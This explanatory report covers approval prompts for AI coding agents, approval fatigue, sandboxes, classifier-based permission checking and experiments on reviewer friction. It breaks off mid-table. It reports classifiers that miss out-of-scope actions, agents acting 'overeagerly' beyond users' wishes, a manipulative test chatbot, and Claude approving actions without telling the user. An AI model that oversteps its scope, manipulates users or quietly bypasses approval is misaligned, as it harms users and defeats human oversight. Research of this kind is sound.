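If an agent guesses a ticket price, a user who notices can correct it after the agent has finished. Other mistakes are permanent, such as deleting a folder that has no backup or emailing a file to the wrong person. Many agents therefore stop before a risky action and show an approval prompt.

### What the prompt shows

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic that can run commands and edit files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's documentation includes a typical approval prompt from the agent's manual mode. It has the heading "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs typed commands), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about similar commands, approve it and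 switch to automatic review, or reject it. Three of the four options approve the command, and two of those also reduce future prompts. Rejecting the command without a comment normally stops the agent.

An approval prompt gives enough information about a routine test run, but when an agent asks to delete a folder, the command may show only the folder's name, not what is in it or who still needs it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that the most informative displays, such as diffs, accompany file edits and plans, while most prompts in commercial products show a single line of command text.

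### What a 93% approval rate means

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the rate at 97%.

As with code reviews, an approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requested actions are dangerous. Very different reviewers could then have similar approval rates:

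| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous actions approved | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous actions | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses the dangerous actions and 60 safe ones | 93% | 0 | 60 |
| Refuses 70 actions at random | 93% | about 9 | about 69 |
| Refuses 70 safe actions | 93% | 10 | 70 |

The perfect reviewer approves more actions than the random one. People also refuse actions for reasons other than danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 65% stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky command.

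Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. People may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with, and because rejecting one is a normal way to ask for changes.

Developers' accounts of their own habits are more direct evidence of fatigue. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% versus 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted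 for how often and how long people had used agents, which might otherwise have explained it.

### Tests with requests known to be dangerous

A request known to be dangerous can show whether a reviewer examines approval prompts, much as a seeded defect tests a code reviewer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

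The testers did somewhat better than chance. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused safe prompts at that rate, refusing at random would have caught only 3% of the dangerous commands. But the testers added little to the classifier, catching 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who reach their fiftieth prompt may also be those who click faster from the start. The low overall rate probably exaggerates the problem, because the testers were in a test environment with no code or data of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default.

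Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better prompts help. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has put the raw invoice data in the file. A standard prompt would not reveal this.

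Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of which were unsafe. The sensitivity figures (d') below are calculated from the pooled refusal rates.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 57% | 10% | 1.4 | 23 s |
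| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 33 s |

People with more informative prompts were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and more willing to refuse (the signal-detection criterion c fell from about 0.8 to 0.2). Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Finally telling people outright that the attachment contained data from the raw invoices may have helped further. It lowered unsafe approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest prompts.

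These rates are much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, partly because half the requests were unsafe and each person saw only 12. When flaws are rare, the low-prevalence effect would make people more reluctant to refuse. At 33 seconds each, reading 100 of the better prompts would also take 55 minutes.

### How people got used to older warnings

Browser security warnings have long had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed over 25 million of them in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, which are often false alarms, the rates were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. One possible reason is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning. These rates have the same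 weakness as Anthropic's 93%, because continuing past a false alarm is the right decision.

Brain imaging shows more directly that attention fades. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. This weakening response to something repeated, called habituation, was less pronounced when the warning kept changing its appearance.

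In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people over a five-day working week and found that attention to warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was slower when the warnings varied in appearance. An agent's prompts could vary in appearance too, but that wouldn't give people the information they need to judge a request, such as what is in a folder.

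Hospitals have the most experience with frequent warnings, such as software alerts about an allergy or a dangerous drug combination when a doctor prescribes a drug. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. The override rate alone doesn't show how many of those decisions were appropriate. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, studied a system that had displayed 157,483 alerts. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate. They judged 92% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of advice related to kidney function.

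Repetition seems to reduce people's response to alerts more than the passage of time does. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell as the proportion of repeated reminders rose, but newly introduced alerts didn't become less effective over time. For coding agents, this suggests removing repeated prompts before redesigning the remaining ones.

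### Fewer prompts

One way to do so is to use a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network connections an agent can reach. Within those limits, the agent can work without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. If all 10 dangerous actions in the example above were among the 160 prompts that remained, about 6% of prompts would involve a dangerous action, up from 1%, and people would have more time to examine each one.

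Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability has to be configured and tasks that need outside access don't work inside it. A sandbox also limits damage without checking whether the work is right, so an agent can still delete the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to change.

An allow list instead names actions that need no approval. A narrow rule, such as one for running a code formatter, removes a prompt that nobody needs to read. But tired users tend to write broad rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules almost as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved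 users who had let the agent act without prompts.

A tool could also learn rules from a user's past approvals. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because they may reflect fatigue. A rule based on such approvals would still apply after the user had recovered.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had flagged, including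 all seven unrequested ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Saw actions selected by a model | 10.0 | 54% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted for every action. Perhaps having set a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups weren't fully randomised, since Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules. People may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, so approving one doesn't necessarily mean they missed something.

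### Sorting by risk and approving plans

A risk-based system interrupts people only when the stakes are high. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels in OpenAI's browser agent, Operator. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

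*Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) offers hospital evidence for this approach by comparing a hospital that sorted alerts by severity with one that didn't. The more informative result is for moderately severe alerts, which clinicians could override. They accepted 29% of these at the hospital with sorting and 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital with sorting didn't let clinicians override those alerts, so the 100% rate isn't evidence that anyone read the warnings.

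Yan's results are less encouraging. When a model selected which actions needed approval, seven of every 10 prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 when people were asked to approve every action. Yet people in the model-selected group blocked slightly fewer of the unrequested actions. There were so few prompts that fatigue may never have set in, so the experiment can't rule out that selective prompting helps over a full working day. Sorting actions by risk also depends on the system labelling them correctly, because nobody sees a dangerous action labelled routine.

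Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. To clear disk space, for example, a user could approve "delete build files older than 30 days" before the agent starts, which is easier to judge than a series of commands. But the user approves the plan before the agent has inspected the files. If one of the old folders holds the only copy of a customer's data, the plan still covers it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted a pause before changes to critical code. Pausing at chosen points can also save time. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found in an experiment with 48 people that confirming intermediate results cut completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

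### Handing approvals to a classifier

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. It was optional at first, but according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. The classifier doesn't check edits within the project folder or actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. For other actions, a fast filter approves whatever looks safe and passes anything doubtful to a second stage, which reasons about it before deciding. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

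Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most needless interruptions but lets more overeager actions through. The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

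Whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who examine every action carefully. Few people may be that careful, judging by the experiment with the testers. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but stresses that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in that experiment.

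Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues found much higher error rates in an outside test, reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). They gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, often without saying exactly which ones. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within it. The classifier in OpenAI's Codex approved 93% of out-of-scope actions, and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%.

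The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results the agent had seen, such as a rule that it could delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests and had the classifiers judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell:

| Classifier | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rules | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the rules |
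|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here instead of 54% because the classifier judged some of the same actions differently the second time.

A person answering a prompt may know whose files the agent should delete, even if they never said so. A classifier that handles approvals instead won't have that information unless the user writes it down. Users can also be unaware that the system is approving actions for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that Anthropic's Claude chatbot sometimes approved actions automatically, without telling the user, even under the setting "Needs approval".

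Asking people to set limits once, before the agent starts, might use their attention better than dozens of prompts. When Yang and colleagues repeated the tasks with the rules included, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But the researchers took the rules from the answer key, and real users would have to think of the right limits themselves. Yan's participants had to set only four limits, and they mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask".

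## When does added friction improve a review?

Showing people fewer prompts gives them more time for each one, but they may still click "Allow" without looking. Some designers therefore add friction, such as a countdown before the approve button works or a question that the reviewer has to answer first.

### What a check is worth

A simple model treats a check as an investment. A person checks an AI output when

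p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the output has an error, q is the chance that checking finds it, L is the loss the error would cause that person, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 2% of an agent's changes to the shop's code are flawed, a check finds half of the flaws, and a missed flaw costs the reviewer 60 minutes of repairs. A check is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, or 36 seconds. A 30-second check pays, but a five-minute one doesn't. It would pay only if more than about 17% of changes were flawed, or if a missed flaw cost the reviewer more than 500 minutes.

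If finding the definition of `subtotal` takes five minutes, the reviewer has good reason to skip the check. A link that opens the definition next to the diff might lower c from five minutes to 30 seconds, which would make the check worthwhile. A ten-second delay on the approve button changes none of the four terms, because the reviewer waits ten seconds whether or not they check the definition.

In this model, a team might want friction because it could make people do checks that mainly benefit others. L includes only the reviewer's own loss. If the shop's owner would lose another nine hours to the flaw, the check is worth six minutes to the two of them together. The reviewer should therefore do the five-minute check, but still has little personal reason to.

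### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from fields such as medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 online workers. For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions but missed the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

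The study compared six designs, and each participant used two of them. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The three forcing designs held back the same suggestion and explanation. In one, participants had to click a button to see them, in another they had to give their own answer first, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds.

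| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. The AI was right on more meals than it got wrong, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong.

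The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, but only about 45 people used each one, so the experiment was too small to tell whether waiting works as well as answering first. The wait also came before the advice, when participants could study the photo and form their own view, whereas a countdown on an approve button comes after the reviewer has seen the AI's work.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Across the designs, people who liked and trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong.

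Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mostly helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy demanding mental work, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the main source by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest. The researchers analysed the groups separately, so these results don't establish that one gained more than the other. People with a high need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate advice, while the others showed no significant difference.

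### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An interface can make AI output easier to check instead of adding friction. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments on this with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Some also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

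Tracing a highlighted path takes far less effort than solving a large maze, but only a little less than solving a small one. As the model predicts, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares and made no clear difference in smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than no explanation, probably because following them took too much effort. In a test with 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion.

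Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which is consistent with the role of the loss L in the model. But in *Raising the Stakes*, a 2025 experiment on high-stakes decisions, people tended to accept wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher. The model allows for this if people doubt they can find an error themselves, since a larger loss is no reason to check when q is close to zero. Time pressure may matter too. In a pathology task described in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on AI advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

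The mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong suggestion came with a path that exposed the mistake. A tool that can turn a path blue where it meets a wall could also reject the suggestion without a human reviewer. By contrast, an AI explaining the shop's pull request might say only that free shipping depends on the value of the goods, which sounds reasonable and doesn't reveal any mistake to the reviewer.

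In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an AI's explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. If an AI highlights the words that led it to call a product review positive, the reader learns what influenced the AI, but not whether the AI was right. But a passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question. They compare this to computing problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

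Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and each time the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the pair didn't outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the last three, the pair did better than either alone, but it also did so with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were published, which could have influenced what they counted as verifiable.

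More recent experiments fit their argument. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 75% but barely changed how often people rejected wrong advice (40% without explanations and 38% with them). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations changed how much people relied on the AI without making their decisions more accurate. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

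Links to evidence don't always help either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that connects claims in AI answers about research papers to the evidence for them. People using it trusted the AI less but did not rely on it less in their writing. *PaperTrail* suggests that learning to use the interface may have taken attention away from the writing task. A link lowers c only if the person can quickly understand what it leads to.

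### Forcing questions, warnings and pauses

Generative AI produces plans and drafts that take longer to check than a single suggestion. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts for tasks such as analysing product reviews. Three of the five tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps, a second had to predict what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

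People who identified assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered "what if" questions missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but not from the group without questions. Doing both did not help more than identifying assumptions alone. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to which questions worked.

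The paper also reports a statistical model that seems to contradict its main result, because the group that identified assumptions comes out as the least accurate. The model most likely counted inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones, since it reverses the order of all four groups and which tasks were harder. If so, the group that identified assumptions was more accurate than the group that had no questions (p = 0.002, without correction for multiple comparisons).

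*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a warning with and without added friction. 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them towards a more expensive, lower-rated hotel. Without a warning, participants followed 72% of the manipulative recommendations. A warning during the conversation lowered this to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

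In the model's terms, people learned from the warning that p was high, while the written reply added work but no information. The researchers did not measure whether the warnings also made people reject honest advice. With only 30 people per group, the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the reply.

Making people work harder to understand the advice has had similarly poor results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of changing an AI's advice. People spent much longer on advice that didn't state its answer directly, but a short disclaimer about relying on the AI worked better. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter the influence of a biased AI.

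Even asking people for their own answer first doesn't always make them less likely to accept wrong AI suggestions. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI responded to a person's answer by explaining why its own was better. These people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as those who saw an ordinary explanation without answering first. The researchers suggest that the tailored explanations were persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of answering first.

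Forced pauses have done better than the simple model predicts. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), non-experts answered science questions and doctors diagnosed illnesses. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final decision and learned whether it was right. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower. Adding pauses when trust was high reduced overreliance. Pauses when trust was low did not stop people from rejecting correct advice.

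A pause can work because people then save less time by skipping the check. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway can do a 30-second check without losing any time. Participants in an experiment may have little else to do while they wait, but a programmer can switch to another window. A ten-second pause also does little for a check that takes five minutes. Delays should therefore work best when the evidence is on the screen and takes only seconds to read.

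### The costs of friction

The most obvious drawback of added friction is the time it takes. A ten-second delay on each of 1,000 changes makes reviewers wait 2.8 hours. If 20 of those changes are flawed and each missed flaw wastes 60 minutes, the delay saves time overall only if it leads reviewers to catch at least three more flaws, raising the detection rate by 15 percentage points. A 30-second question about each change would have to raise it by 45 points.

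People also resent friction and look for ways around it. In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A reviewer who must explain each approval can type "looks good" every time without thinking, which may give a manager false confidence.

Friction can also do harm by leading reviewers to reject correct output, which is harder to notice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, while their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. One group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other and was 2.7 points less accurate. That is the expected difference if people replaced answers that were 85% accurate with answers that were 25% accurate (4.5 × 0.6 = 2.7). The experiment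 did not use friction to make people reject advice, but friction that had the same effect would lower accuracy just as much.

The simple model leaves out the time lost to needless rejections. Suppose a check also leads the reviewer to reject 5% of sound changes, and each needless rejection wastes ten minutes. With 98% of changes sound, the average loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 minutes per check, or about 29 seconds. A check that seemed to save 36 seconds then saves only about seven, so even the 30-second version takes more time than it saves.

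Defenders of friction can reply that resentment doesn't show that a design has failed, since people in the meal experiment tended to catch more errors with the designs they liked least. Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only to the small fraction of decisions where it is likely to improve the result substantially. If a tool asked a 30-second question about only 50 of the 1,000 changes, the questions would take 25 minutes in total, and catching one more flaw would make up for that time.

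It is hard to select the right cases for added friction. Srinivasan and Thomason decided when to add pauses by asking people after every question how much they trusted the AI. They also tried to infer trust from how people used the AI, but could not reliably tell when it was high or low. Selecting changes by risk has the same drawbacks as risk labels, which miss many flawed changes and may make reviewers less careful with changes not labeled risky.

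### Matching friction to the decision

For routine decisions that are easy to reverse, such as accepting a small code change, the evidence favours making checks quicker over making approval slower. The reviewer of the shop's pull request should see the definition of `subtotal` without searching for it. Rejecting a change should also be easy. If rejecting a flawed change takes 20 minutes of explanation, catching the flaw saves the reviewer 40 minutes instead of 60, and the check is worth only 24 seconds.

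Deliberate friction is easier to justify when an action is rare, hard to undo and likely to harm people other than the reviewer. Before an agent deletes a shared folder, the interface could list the files and their owners and ask which files someone still needs. Unlike a countdown or an "Are you sure?" box, this question would make the reviewer look at the evidence. The experiments on identifying assumptions give some support to such questions, but none tested them on irreversible actions by an agent.

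Asking for the reviewer's own answer first makes sense when that answer is likely to be useful and takes little time. Before showing the shop's diff, a tool could ask whether a customer who uses a 20-euro voucher on a 60-euro order should get free shipping. A reviewer who says no has a reason to question `subtotal`. But someone has to think of vouchers to ask that question. And if people are right 25% of the time on a task and the AI is right 85% of the time, asking them to answer first could easily make the final decision worse.

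## How should an oversight interface be tested?

Suppose the shop's developers are considering a panel that shows the definition of `subtotal` beside the diff. They could test whether it helps by giving it to some reviewers but not others and comparing how many defects each group finds. The comparison is useful only if nothing else could explain the result.

### Choosing the changes

The best test items come from the team's own recent work. A pull request by the shop's agent, with its real description, length and test results, is more realistic than a textbook exercise. The team then plants several kinds of defects, because a display can help with one kind and not another. The panel might expose `subtotal` but not help reviewers notice a refund that the agent forgot to handle. Most of the defects should be silent, so the team has to confirm that the flawed versions pass the automatic tests.

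Fregnan and colleagues designed their experiment on file order to rule out other explanations. They invented the code change so that nobody could have seen it before, made the two defective files almost equally long (44 and 46 lines), and avoided links between them. They planted two unrelated defects so that participants wouldn't concentrate on one type. They also limited the change to five files because they expected more people to drop out of a longer review.

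The test also needs correct items, and a study of airport security shows a good way to make them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, used 600 X-ray images of luggage in two versions, with and without a weapon or other threat. No screener saw both versions of the same image. The shop could show a flawed change to half of its reviewers and the correct version to the other half. If people object more often to the flawed version, the defect must be the reason, since the two versions are otherwise the same. Some of the correct changes should look odd, or reviewers could do well by objecting to anything unusual.

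Participants should know that some changes may have problems, but not how many. A test in which half of the changes are flawed yields the most information per hour. But because flaws are rarer at work, it also makes people more willing to object than they would be there. Such a test is therefore better for comparing interfaces than for estimating everyday detection rates. Participants should get their results only at the end, because those in the silent-defect experiment did better once they had seen their mistakes.

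A pilot test helps remove confusing instructions and unworkable tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues changed both their interface and their tasks after a pilot with six people. But the pilot did not reveal how much the six silent defects differed in difficulty, which is unsurprising with so few people.

### What to record

For each item, the team should record the reviewer's verdict and confidence, the line they objected to and their reason, when they first noted a problem, and the total time. Someone who doesn't know which interface the reviewer used should then compare the reasons with a written answer key. The team can use the results to calculate the detection and false alarm rates, and from them sensitivity (d') and response bias (c).

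The answer key should state how serious each defect is. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the issues that AI comments added were mostly minor, and a simple count would make them look like progress.

More elaborate measurements may not be worth the trouble. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses and their heartbeat and breathing with a watch, but neither device reliably predicted whether someone would find a defect. A keystroke log was more informative. People spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, in tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it.

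### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose that reviewers find 40% of defects without the panel and 55% with it. That is a large improvement, but a small test could easily miss it. Researchers usually want a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of a significant result (here at the 5% level) if the difference is real. The number of flawed items that people must judge with each interface is then:

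n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For the shop's panel:

n = (1.96 × 0.706 + 0.84 × 0.698)² / 0.15² ≈ 173

The square in the denominator makes small improvements very expensive to detect:

| Detection rates with the two interfaces | Flawed items to judge with each interface |
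|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 42 |
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 40% and 55% | 173 |
| 40% and 50% | 388 |
| 40% and 45% | 1,534 |

The number of sound items has to be calculated separately. To distinguish a false alarm rate of 10% from one of 20%, people would have to judge 199 sound items with each interface.

Most studies of oversight interfaces are small. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people judged 24 wrong answers with each display. A test of that size has about an 18% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 55% in the share of wrong answers people catch. The observed gap would have to be at least 28 percentage points to be significant, so a significant improvement in a test this small is probably exaggerated.

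### Several judgements from one person

The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but one person's judgements are not. Skilled reviewers tend to find many of the defects and careless ones tend to miss many, so a reviewer's tenth judgement adds less information than a new reviewer's first. In the extreme case, if each person found either every defect or none, 17 people making ten judgements each would provide only as much information as 17 independent judgements, not 170.

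Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of judgements by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same person. ρ is 0 if who does the judging makes no difference, and 1 if each person's judgements are all the same. With ten flawed items per person and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The shop would then need 329 judgements with each interface, which means 33 people per group instead of 18.

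The shop can't know ρ in advance. The silent-defect experiment gives an estimate of about 0.07, based on how many people fixed both, one or neither of their two defects. But with only 36 people, the true value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4.

If everyone uses both interfaces, the team can compare each person with themselves, and differences in skill largely cancel out. The analysis then has to make that comparison within each person, because pooling everyone's results can mislead, as eye-tracking data from Dissanayake and colleagues show. Across all silent-defect tasks, people's eyes stopped at fewer points per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it (147 versus 167). But for the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other, the eyes stopped at about seven more points per minute in the task where they succeeded. The first comparison mixed differences between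 people with differences between successful and unsuccessful reviews.

### When an easy task looks like a better interface

Differences between tasks can be just as misleading. In the same experiment, everyone used the same interface, but people fixed 15 of the 24 silent defects in the billing and tags tasks and only 4 of the 24 in the attendance and conflicts tasks. If the researchers had used one interface for the first pair of tasks and another for the second, an ordinary exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.003 for a difference that had nothing to do with the interface.

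Counterbalancing prevents this. The shop divides its changes into two sets, each with every kind of defect and some sound changes, and assigns reviewers at random to four equal groups:

| Group | First half of the session | Second half |
|---|---|---|
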